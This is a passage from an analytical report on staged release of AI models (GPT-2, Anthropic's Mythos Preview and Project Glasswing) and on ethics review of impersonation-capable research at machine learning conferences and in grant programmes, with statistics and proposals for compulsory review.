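By August, about six months after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated it. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a similar model that month, partly to show that it could be done.

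OpenAI released its largest version more than two months later. It acknowledged that other developers had published larger models since August, but said it had kept to its original plan so that the field would have an example of a complete staged release. The last part of the delay therefore did little to keep the capability from anyone.

Restraint spread to some other developers. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released their news-writing model, GROVER, in stages, and the company Hugging Face decided not to publish some of its own models. This is encouraging for the field-wide restraint that Shevlane and Dafoe recommend. But a single team that refuses to hold back can end the delay for everyone. OpenAI also found it hard to learn how far other teams had got, so it could not tell how much time it had.

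### Whether the caution was justified

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, the press was sceptical about the earlier warnings. The Next Web ran the headline "Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release ..." (2019).

GROVER's developers raised a more substantial objection, arguing that publishing large text generators helps defenders because their largest model could identify text from its own family with 92% accuracy. Solaiman and colleagues replied that release also enables misuse and that no detector is perfect. They had also built their best detector from a type of model not designed to write text, so defenders may not have needed the generator itself. Defenders did need examples of its output, but OpenAI had published those in May while still withholding the two largest versions.

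OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse by November. This cannot show that the delay prevented misuse, since people had not visibly misused the versions they already had. GPT-2 still could not easily produce convincing messages consistently without a person checking them, which probably deterred the less skilled misusers whom OpenAI could observe. A full release in February might well have done little harm, but OpenAI did not have this evidence then.

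OpenAI had also wanted to give the public time to become more suspicious of what it read. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happened, and the Cornell studies suggest any change would have been slow. People who noticed inaccuracies in GPT-2's articles often explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) calls staged release a recommended tactic but gives an example of how it can fail. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before publishing the weights. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days later.

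### Giving Mythos Preview to defenders first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available, because the model could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives this delay a more specific purpose than GPT-2's: to help defenders secure their systems before such capabilities spread. Through the programme of the same name, the company offered the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

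OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size and let anyone download each version. Anthropic staged access to Claude Mythos Preview by user and kept the weights, so it could choose who used the model and withdraw their access. It also asked those users to find and repair flaws.

The value of a head start depends on how far ahead the model was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, separates finding a flaw from exploiting one, since an attacker has to do both. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them on exploitation, into an index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

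Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Twenty-one organisations recorded serious flaws at 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but they had also begun spending far more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for that money. In the heavily checked open-source program curl, Mythos Preview found one confirmed minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage might be that it raised fewer false alarms overall and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

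The security specialist Bruce Schneier was harsher in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calling the programme a "fantastic PR move" and denying that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's doubts partly support that denial, but its index is good evidence of a real advance in exploiting flaws.

### The general release on 9 June

The restriction on this class of model lasted nine weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) describes as the first model of this class that anyone could use. According to *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (Bloomberg, 2026), safeguards redirected certain requests about cybersecurity and biology to another model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic released the same model with fewer safeguards under the name Mythos 5.

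A week earlier, Anthropic had said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level cyber capabilities. Anthropic seems to have avoided this problem in the public model by sacrificing much of its usefulness for security work. If the safeguards held, the public got a more capable general assistant while the cyber capability stayed restricted. The June release therefore did not by itself end the defenders' head start.

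Anthropic says the US government later used export controls to order a halt to all use of both models. Such an order is possible because Anthropic and its cloud partners run the models on their own servers, whereas no government could have recalled the copies of GPT-2 on people's computers. By October, Anthropic was offering a newer Mythos model to approved security professionals, with three levels of access for different kinds of work.

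### How many flaws defenders fixed

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. Each entry begins as a coded fingerprint of the finding, which lets outsiders check later that Anthropic has not altered the details. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted the entries as they stood on 2 November 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the result:

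| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the number fixed had risen by only 15 since early September, and calls the result "a staggering failure".

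The ledger probably understates the repairs, though. On the same date, Anthropic's (2026) dashboard showed 629 of 5,087 reported flaws patched, or about 12%. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) had already noted a gap between the two sources in September, when the dashboard showed 421 patched and the ledger 202. By the later date, the dashboard total had risen by 208 and the ledger total by 15. Anthropic reveals a flaw's details in the ledger only after a waiting period, which may explain part of the gap, but it has not reconciled the figures in a way that lets outsiders check the higher one.

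Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that both totals also leave out repairs that partners made to their own products. There could be many of these. According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing the model, more than all the fixes marked in the ledger.

Not all of the 4,866 unfixed reports describe dangerous flaws. Anthropic sent maintainers more than 3,000 reports without an independent check, often because the maintainers had asked for every finding. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, received 45 reports in the autumn. Of the 34 that he and his colleagues had published, 19 described no security flaw, six described minor ones and nine were still awaiting a decision. Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are real covers only those that outside security firms have reviewed, and it counts flaws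 that somebody had already reported or that the maintainer does not intend to fix.

Two further criticisms from VulnCheck are less convincing. It treats the rise in duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic waits, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a second entry for one of the company's own findings. The 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them are better evidence for VulnCheck's point. VulnCheck also doubts that the flaws were much use to attackers, because it found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. But the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the important flaws in time.

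The main obstacle was human labour. Anthropic said in October, in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), that it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had been able to review only about 6,000. Someone, often a volunteer, then has to write each fix, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, according to the dashboard text copied by Openwall (2026). By November the patched share had doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

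### Repair time against replication time

The two cases suggest a simple test of whether a delay will protect anyone. Let D be the length of the delay, R the time defenders need to finish a repair, and C the time until somebody else reproduces the capability and makes it available to misusers. All three start when the developer first warns the defenders. Misusers get the capability either when the developer releases it or when someone else does, whichever comes first, so the repair is finished in time only if

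R < min(D, C)

The developer can make D longer but usually has little control over C. Once D is longer than C, further delay achieves nothing. A long enough delay can therefore protect people fully only if

R < C

R includes checking the flaw, writing the fix and getting people to install it. C covers leaks as well as independent work, so C was only 12 days for Stable Diffusion's weights. Announcing a capability can also shorten C, because other teams learn what is possible.

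For GPT-2, C was about six months. R had no clear end, because the "repair" consisted of a more sceptical public and better detectors, and OpenAI still considered its detector inadequate in November. The delay could not satisfy the inequality, but it let OpenAI look for misuse of the smaller versions before releasing the larger ones.

The test applies separately to each of the thousands of flaws. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month lead would put the date at about November 2026, with wide uncertainty. In May, Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. A flaw patched that quickly easily passes the test, if users install the patch. But the average probably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, which would make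 it too low for the rest. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers patched about three flaws a day. At that rate, they would need almost four years to work through the remaining reports, though many of those are minor or mistaken.

Glasswing has therefore probably helped organisations with paid staff, such as Mozilla, much more than projects that depend on a few volunteers. Money and people to write patches would help those projects more than a longer delay would, because they reduce R.

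A fingerprint matcher can pass the test. Suppose a researcher privately warns a phone manufacturer about a synthetic print that matches many people. The manufacturer takes three months to write and test an update with a stricter threshold, and most owners install it over the next three, so R is six months. If another laboratory would need a year to reproduce the print, C is twelve months, and a six-month delay protects most owners. If the other laboratory would publish after four months, the delay protects only those who install the update in its first month. Phones that no longer receive updates fail the test however long the researcher waits.

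A person's voice fails it too if the repair has to make the voice safe again. Nobody can issue a new voice to someone whose recordings are online, so R is infinite and no delay is long enough. Defenders can, however, rely less on voices. A bank might replace its voice checks in nine months. That would have been soon enough for the Google model that a student copied after about a year, but too slow for the withheld models that had commercial rivals within weeks or from the start. A family can agree in one evening to hang up and call back on a known number, which works whether or not anyone has withheld a model.

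## Ethics review at machine learning conferences

Researchers who want to present a paper at a major conference must first let outsiders read it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic set the terms of their own delays. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in machine learning, has had an ethics review since 2020. NeurIPS rarely rejects a paper on ethical grounds, and biology journals almost never refuse one for fear of misuse.

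### From an ethics flag to a decision

Several reviewers judge each paper's science, and an area chair oversees them. NeurIPS (2026) lets any of them flag a paper for a separate ethics review if they think it may violate the conference's code of ethics. Ethics reviewers then comment on the risks and recommend changes. The authors can reply, and the area chair and ordinary reviewers take the comments into account.

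Ethics reviewers cannot reject papers themselves. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) described review by the programme committee, made up of the ordinary reviewers and the chairs above them, as the "sole decision-making process" for papers. In extreme cases the programme chairs, who lead the committee, may reject a paper on ethical grounds however good its science is. In past cases the authors received guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit the paper.

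The main ethics review in 2026 lasted two weeks in July, and each volunteer took up to five papers. Authors cannot upload a new version during the discussion, so they can only promise changes. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues) reports that in 2021 the organisers only checked whether authors had followed the ethics reviewers' advice if acceptance depended on it.

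### What the code expects of impersonation research

Under the code, authors should discuss whether people could use their method for theft, fraud or harassment, or to impersonate public figures and influence politics. A paper on voice cloning falls under this rule. But the rule only concerns what authors write, so those who admit that their model could help a fraudster have complied.

The code is stricter about releasing models. Those with a high risk of misuse should have "necessary safeguards to allow for controlled use of the model". Its only example is making users agree to a code of conduct, which is much like the tick-box declarations that failed to stop Consumer Reports from cloning an employee's voice. A conference reviewer could ask for something stronger, such as managed access, but the code sets no minimum.

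Under the NeurIPS 2026 rules, authors who reveal a security flaw should also follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. If the researchers who attacked Amazon's face matcher had submitted their paper to NeurIPS that year, a reviewer could have cited this rule to ask whether they had warned the company.

The NeurIPS ethics code also promotes openness by requiring every paper to include enough information for others to reproduce its results. Authors can meet this requirement by describing their method instead of releasing code or model weights. NeurIPS can therefore accept papers like Microsoft's on VALL-E and VASA-1, which explained a model without releasing it.

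### What reviewers flagged and missed in 2021

*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, by the organisers Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), gives the fullest account of the process in practice. They recruited 105 ethics reviewers and wanted the reviews to be "educational, not prohibitive". Reviewers flagged 265 of the 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%. The chairs accepted eight papers on condition that the authors dealt with ethical problems, and all eight eventually appeared. They rejected one on ethical grounds, partly because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions. The rejection did not mean that the work should never be published.

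Common concerns among ethics reviewers included models that generate faces or convert one voice into another. The reviewers often thought that researchers had not considered misuse of these models carefully enough. They also criticised researchers who attacked publicly deployed systems without properly warning those responsible before publication.

But the ordinary reviewers had failed to flag some of the papers on generating faces and voices. The organisers found these only late in the process, by searching the submissions for keywords, and do not report how many the search found. The American Society for Microbiology's journals, by contrast, automatically search every manuscript for worrying terms. A routine search would suit face and voice generation well because authors seldom have a reason to avoid words such as "face" and "voice". It would not have caught LoRA, a method for adapting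 models that people later used to make sexual deepfakes, because the paper introducing it was about language models.

A flag may affect a paper's chances even without a formal ethical rejection. In 2021, NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers (about 42), compared with 25.6% of all submissions. It is unclear how much of this difference was due to ethics, because some reviewers flagged papers they disliked for other reasons, such as poorly presented results. Ordinary reviewers can also lower a paper's score over ethical problems, and the 2026 review form lists "unaddressed ethical considerations" as one possible reason for the lowest score. The single ethical rejection in 2021 may therefore understate how much ethical concerns influenced decisions.

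### Two committees and the same 882 papers

In a 2021 experiment, NeurIPS had two committees independently review the same 882 submissions. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

| | Second committee flagged | Second committee did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee flagged | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| First committee did not flag | 19 | 840 | 859 |
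| Total | 22 | 860 | 882 |

If the committees had chosen papers at random, the expected overlap would have been

882 × (23 ÷ 882) × (22 ÷ 882) ≈ 0.6 papers

An overlap of three is about five times the overlap expected by chance, and would occur by luck in only about one in 50 such experiments. The flags therefore carried some information about the papers. But when one committee flagged a paper, the other had only about a 13% chance of flagging it too. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.11. The committees agreed on 96% of the papers, almost entirely because both left most papers unflagged.

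If every flag was correct and every paper that deserved a flag was equally likely to get one, the overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many papers the committees missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. The second committee flagged 22 papers, including 3 of the 23 on the first committee's list. If it caught the same share of all the deserving papers, there were about 169 of them (22 × 23 ÷ 3), and it missed 87%.

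That number is probably too high, because many flags were mistaken. Of the flagged papers that received two ethics reviews, neither reviewer saw a problem in about 35%, and the reviewers disagreed about another 26%. If a third of each committee's flags were mistaken, and the committees never mistakenly flagged the same paper, the estimate falls to about 75 deserving papers, of which each committee caught about one in five. Counting every disagreement as a mistaken flag too raises that share to about a third. These estimates are uncertain, because the committees flagged only three of the same papers and some papers are easier to recognise than others. Still, they suggest that each committee missed most of the papers that deserved a review.

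Better instructions might help, but even ethics reviewers, who are chosen for their expertise, disagree about what counts as a problem. The result for a voice-cloning paper could therefore depend on whether any ordinary reviewer noticed the risk and, if one did, on which two ethics reviewers received the paper.

### NeurIPS figures since 2021

| Year | Papers flagged | Share of submissions | Outcomes in the organisers' figures |
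|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 265 | 2.9% | Eight conditional acceptances and one rejection |
| 2022 | 500 or 474 | 4.6% or 4.4% | Advice to reject, or accept conditionally, four dataset papers |
| 2023 | 502 | 3.8% | None given |
| 2024 | 958 | 5.5% | None given |

The 2021 row covers the main conference track. A separate datasets track had ten more flagged papers and one rejection partly on ethical grounds.

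The organisers released two sets of totals for 2022. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022), published that November, reported 419 flagged papers in the main track and 81 in the datasets track. A year later, NeurIPS (2023) gave the 2022 figures as 362 and 112. Neither account explains the difference. Removing mistaken flags could have lowered the main-track figure but could not have raised the datasets-track figure.

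Mistaken flags were common. In 2022 reviewers flagged 115 main-track papers without choosing a category of concern, and someone had to check each one by hand. All but 12 had no apparent ethical problem. The organisers also had to search again for keywords such as facial recognition and biometric data generation to find papers that reviewers had missed.

The share of flagged papers fell in 2023. The organisers thought this showed that researchers were treating ethics more seriously, but main-track reviewers also now had to name a specific concern, which may have discouraged careless flags. The following year, NeurIPS (2024) recorded almost twice as many flags. These swings probably reflect changes in how reviewers use the flag at least as much as changes in the research.

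The figures also do not separate out flagged papers that could have helped someone impersonate a person. The closest category is "inappropriate potential applications and impact", which reviewers chose for 52 papers in 2021, 47 in 2022 and 76 in 2023, but it also covers other subjects, including human rights. Finding out whether the process had changed this kind of research would require counting such papers separately and checking what the ethics reviewers asked for and whether the authors did it.

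NeurIPS has recruited many more ethics reviewers. The NeurIPS (2025) fact sheet lists 641 but does not give the number of flagged papers. At the 2024 rate, the 21,575 main-track submissions in 2025 would have produced about 1,180 flags. If each flagged paper received two reviews, ethics reviewers would have averaged fewer than four papers each, so a shortage of reviewers should not have been the main obstacle.

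Finding the papers that need ethics review may be harder. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), submissions more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, and the organisers had to take on more first-time area chairs. They also warned that existing reviewers might not know enough about new subjects. A reviewer who struggles to judge the science of an unfamiliar speech model is less likely to see how someone could misuse it.

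### Rules at other conferences

Other conferences have similar procedures but set different limits on an author's responsibility. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) strongly encourages authors to propose ways of reducing risks, but accepts that they need not fully address risks from "general-purpose methods being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways". This would probably excuse the inventors of LoRA, but should not excuse someone who submits a voice-cloning model in 2026, when fraud with cloned voices is neither speculative nor hard to foresee.

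Computer vision conferences matter more for faces and fingerprints. CVPR, one of the main ones, only "urged" authors in its 2026 submission rules to consult its ethics guidelines. Its 2024 guidelines, which derive from the 2021 NeurIPS text, tell researchers to consider negative effects on society. The *Ethics Guidelines* of ICCV, its sister conference, allowed reviewers to refer papers with significant ethical concerns to an advisory committee.

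Biometrics researchers do not treat impersonation as suspicious in itself. FoundGen-Bio's *Call for Papers*, for a workshop at CVPR 2026, invited work on generating deepfakes, synthetic fingerprints and attacks on biometric systems, as well as work on detection, security and ethics. This fits the field's openness, but it also means that reviewers in the field see such papers as normal.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs several conferences on language technology, has a shared reviewing service called ACL Rolling Review. The service's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* define a substantial ethical issue as one that brings "an increased risk of harm outside the current norms" of the field. Once many teams have published voice-cloning models, another one may fall within those norms even if it makes fraud easier. The test works best on the first paper to introduce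 a danger, when reviewers have the least experience of it.

The ACL's advice is also inconsistent about future misuse. The same guidelines list an author's failure to consider harmful uses as an ethical problem, but its advice to conference organisers limits ethics chairs to how researchers did their work, excluding "future uses beyond what authors discuss". Authors who don't mention impersonation could then avoid questions that more candid authors would have to answer. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) add in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* that a dataset on a sensitive subject does not need a full ethics review merely because it might be dual-use.

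ACL reviewers can recommend withholding a model. Their guidelines give the example of software that would identify people as gay or transgender, including some who had not told anyone and some it misclassified. The reviewer in the example sees no way to avoid this harm and concludes that the best the authors can do is promise not to release their model, data and code. A reviewer could apply the same reasoning to a voice model, although others might still be able to build one from the published method.

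### How often language conferences act

ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences* collects figures from several conferences. The association or its branches also run the NAACL, EMNLP and EACL meetings.

| Conference | Flagged | Reviewed for ethics | Listed as conditional acceptances | Listed as ethical rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2020 | 15 | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 113 | 15 | 4 |
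| ACL 2021 | 247 | 195 | 28 | 0 |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | 51 | 4 |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |
| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

Rejection looks more common here than at NeurIPS, but the last two columns mix advice with final decisions. The four rejections at NAACL 2021 and the four at ACL 2024 were recommendations from the ethics committees. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) explains that only one of the four ACL papers was later submitted to the conference, which rejected it. Of seven papers with serious problems that were submitted, the conference rejected four and accepted three. The 51 conditional acceptances listed that year include papers with only minor problems.

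Ethics chairs do not always find out what happened to their advice. The ethics chair for EACL 2026 learned only after authors had received their decisions that no papers had been conditionally accepted.

Most of these cases probably had little to do with imitating people. The 2024 committee mainly saw problems with collecting texts, attacking language models, and using those models in sensitive fields such as health and law. It recommended that work on attacks follow the norms of security research, including warning the company privately before publication. Researchers who attack a fingerprint or voice matcher could follow the same advice.

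### What authors write about misuse

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, for example by stating that the requirement was "not applicable". The average statement was 169 words long, and authors used words related to "positive" more often than words related to "negative".

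Statements in computer vision papers, which include much of the research on generating faces, averaged 166 words. Those in language papers averaged 223, excluding OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, whose statement ran to 4,337 words. Length is a poor measure of thought, but it is hard to describe a serious risk and a way to reduce it in a short paragraph that also covers the benefits.

NeurIPS replaced the requirement with a checklist in 2021 and only encouraged authors to discuss harm. Liu and colleagues then found a discussion of social effects in 32.9% of accepted papers, whereas 90% of authors had attempted a statement the year before. The two figures are not strictly comparable because Liu and colleagues searched for particular phrases, but this probably doesn't explain such a large drop. A check of a dozen papers that the search had passed over also found no missed discussions.

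Few of the remaining statements led to action. In a random sample of 231, 14% mentioned malicious users, such as people who might make deepfakes. Only 11% proposed a way to reduce harm, and only five papers, or 2.2%, had put one into practice. Some authors wrote as if misuse were entirely beyond their control. That is more plausible for someone who has proved a theorem than for someone who has built a voice-cloning model and can at least withhold the weights.

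Ethics reviewers also focused on the text of papers. Liu and colleagues read 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers and found that two thirds recommended adding material and 6% recommended removing some. One reviewer asked the authors to remove an example of an attack, the kind of small redaction that biologists have argued over. Another warned that white supremacists could use a voice-conversion system to harass people.

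A reviewer of an image-generation paper recognised that people could misuse the method but did not think this should prevent acceptance, since the problem was not unique to the paper. Biology reviewers often reason the same way, which is fair to individual authors but does nothing about the gradual progress of a whole field.

Authors who replied to these reviews always agreed to at least some of the suggested changes. This is good evidence that the process can improve papers, but the sample leaves out 215 flagged papers that were rejected, whose reviews stayed private and may have been harsher.

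### Review after the paper is public

A conference can change only the version of a paper that it publishes. NeurIPS lets authors post preprints and provides a template for them, so that researchers can share their work early and have a dated record of it. Its 2024 and 2025 fact sheets give the numbers of submissions, acceptances and reviewers, but not how many submissions were already online.

Conference ethics review can begin after impersonation research is already public. Microsoft published its paper on VASA-1, a system for animating a photograph, online in April 2024. The paper later appeared at that year's NeurIPS, which scheduled its main ethics review to begin on 15 July (NeurIPS, 2024). By then the method had been public for about three months and Microsoft had already decided to withhold the model, so an ethics reviewer could have changed little except the paper's discussion of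 risks.

In *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021), the programme chairs of NAACL 2021 similarly argue, but for a different reason, that ethics review should happen as far as possible before submission, while researchers are still designing the study. They had accepted seven papers conditionally and eventually rejected one of them. Most of the conditions concerned research on human participants or the terms of service of websites that supplied data. The chairs felt they lacked the time and legal knowledge to judge such matters once a study was complete.

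They preferred to rely on universities' legal departments and institutional review boards (IRBs). An IRB checks how research participants are treated, unlike an IRE, which assesses dangerous biology. IRB approval can take months of discussion with the researchers, which a conference timetable does not allow.

The ethics chairs of the same conference, writing for NAACL (2021), agreed that researchers should consider ethics from the start. If a team has collected data in a way that violates people's privacy, adding a paragraph to the paper cannot fix that. But they wanted ordinary reviewers to keep considering research's effects on society, and hoped this would eventually become a routine part of judging a paper.

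For impersonation, the ethics chairs' combination seems more useful. An IRB could ask, before training began, whether the people whose recordings would train a voice model had agreed to it. The person whose voice a fraudster later clones is not a participant, so a board that looks only at participants could approve the project without considering the main victim. The programme chairs acknowledged that IRBs would need to learn more about AI's effects on society. Nobody knows at the design stage how good the clones will be, which is a reason to check again before release.

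The programme chairs also asked what would happen to authors without an IRB or legal department, and suggested that the ACL could set up a standing board for them. This could help independent researchers, but only those who wanted to publish at the association's conferences.

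## Proposals for compulsory review and the objections to them

A conference's ethics reviewers see a project only if its authors submit it, usually once the work is finished. Other designs would make review a condition of something researchers need earlier, such as a grant, or of releasing the model. Most of these designs are still proposals, but Stanford University has run one since 2020.

### Extending biology's category to generative AI

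Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, want to apply biologists' category of dual use research of concern (DURC) to generative AI. They took the seven effects that can make a biology experiment DURC and looked for a digital counterpart to each. For example, they compare an experiment that makes a vaccine less effective to a model whose output defeats watermarks and fact-checking. They compare an experiment that lets a pathogen infect new hosts to a fall in cost that lets new groups misuse a model. They focus mostly on language models, but also identify the imitation of human speech and appearance as a special risk.

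Under the DURC label, developers would test their models for deliberate abuse, let independent testers look for unintended harm, and publish the results alongside the model. They would also check their training data and add watermarks that users don't notice but software can easily find. Agreed rules would divide responsibility among the people who design, train, sell and use a system. The label would not ban anything, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis leave open whether a government would enforce these measures or the industry would police itself.

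The proposal's main weakness is its breadth. Dual-use research of concern is meant to be a narrow category, but Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that research on generative AI as a whole can fall within it. A committee could not use such a broad category to decide which papers to read first. A narrower rule might require review only when the released material lets someone imitate a particular person without that person's help.

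Grinbaum and Adomaitis also see practical problems. DURC rules work mainly through government grants, which the largest AI developers don't need. Earlier American guidance asked biologists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", a standard few scientists could apply. They argue that part of the DURC label's value would be symbolic, since it would show that politicians recognise how much the technology matters.

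### Stanford's condition on research grants

Stanford enforces its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) by withholding money from applicants to certain AI grant programmes until they complete it. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that the university's existing institutional review board could not do this job because, under federal guidance, such boards should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research".

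Applicants write a statement describing the risks their project poses to society and how they will address them. The funding programme first selects proposals on scientific merit and sends only those to the ESR. At least two panel members read each proposal, including one who knows the broad field and one who brings a different perspective, such as philosophy or sociology. They score their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. It then either clears a project or asks the team to respond, more than once if necessary. The panel can recommend refusing the grant, but the funding programme makes the final decision.

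In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals. It asked all six teams seeking large grants, and 10 of the 35 seeking small ones, to respond to its concerns. It eventually supported every project. In a survey of the small-grant teams, 58% of respondents said the process had influenced their research design, and all were willing to go through it again. Twelve of the 35 teams did not reply, and if the ESR influenced none of them, the share across all 35 falls to about 38%. Bernstein and colleagues had no record of the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few of the researchers had applied to the programme because of the ESR.

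One of their cases shows how modest the changes could be. A team developing a sensor that measures stress at work recognised that repressive governments and employers could use it for surveillance. The panel asked for specific design features to prevent this. The team's answer covered protecting its data but not what would happen once a company sold the sensor. The panel eventually accepted the team's promise to explain the design's privacy protections in all its papers. Other engineers might copy those protections, but an employer who wanted to spy on staff could ignore them.

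The process has continued, and in a letter to the National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for AI research, reported that the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million. Deliberate misuse had come up in 61% of the institute's projects. In one of them, a team planning software to predict which new chemicals are toxic realised that someone could use it to find poisons. The team proposed telling users what the tool was for and monitoring its use. The panel encouraged stronger measures, so the researchers consulted federal officials, companies and other scientists, and found the existing guidance inadequate. They went back to the ESR, which then developed its own framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. This case is good evidence that an early review can make a team take a danger seriously, though nobody can tell whether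 it prevented any misuse.

Review of this kind can work on a larger scale. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how the European Union put every proposal it was considering for funding through an ethics procedure, which began with a checklist that applicants completed. But these procedures may not cover misuse. According to *Thorny Roses* (2023), ethics boards typically review machine learning projects that involve human subjects or annotators, and rarely consider the wider effects of the research on society.

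A single review at the grant stage also comes before anyone knows how well a model will work. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, would have teams assess their work while writing the proposal, within eight weeks of starting, and at the end. They would score the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales, and an independent body would check their judgement. Depending on the result, a team could publish freely or withhold methods or data, and in rare cases would have to stop. RAND designed this for its own biosecurity research, but repeated assessment would also suit voice cloning, where a team might expect its model to need ten minutes of speech and discover at the end that three seconds are enough.

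### Publication rules from the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and universities, concentrated on the moment of publication. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations:

- Researchers should report what their work adds, why they did it, what its consequences might be and how much computing it took.
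- They should discuss those consequences routinely with colleagues.
- Research leaders should review possible consequences early in a project.
- Leaders should praise people who point out risks.
- Conferences and journals should judge how well authors have considered the consequences.
- They should also set up a separate process for deciding whether a paper is too risky to publish in full.

The computing figure matters because it indicates how much a misuser would have to spend to train a similar model.

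Under the last two recommendations, ordinary reviewers would judge only how well authors discuss the risks of their work. A panel from several disciplines would judge the danger itself and could suggest redaction, a staged release or giving the code only to vetted people. If the same reviewers did both, authors who described a risk frankly might have their papers rejected for it, and others would learn to say less. For the same reason, the Partnership on AI warns the panel not to rely only on the risks that authors disclose.

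The Partnership also suggests sorting AI research into risk levels, as biologists do with microorganisms. One feature that might put research at a higher level is enabling "the impersonation of humans or human capabilities". Under such a rule, a voice-cloning paper would go to the panel even if no reviewer flagged it. The Partnership encourages the field to consider an advisory body like the NSABB, but notes that an American board could not cover a worldwide field and that the H5N1 dispute left the NSABB's influence uncertain.

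A more recent proposal, in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), is that conferences ask authors to name foreseeable military uses of their work and let them attach conditions to its use. Online repositories would store these conditions in machine-readable form. The conditions might restrain a company that cares about its reputation, but a telephone fraudster would ignore them. The paper also asserts that major AI conferences do not systematically assess dual-use risks. That is too sweeping for NeurIPS, whose code asks authors about misuse, but it fairly describes how haphazardly reviewers flag papers.

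### Reviewing the model instead of the paper

Review could instead cover the weights or the finished product rather than the paper. Ovadya and Whittlestone set out the options such a reviewer would have, separating what a team releases, when, and to whom. A team could publish its paper immediately and hold the weights for later. It might reconsider releasing them every two months, or wait for a particular event, such as another team publishing the same technique. Outsiders who passed an audit could be assigned a safety level and get access to everything at that level.

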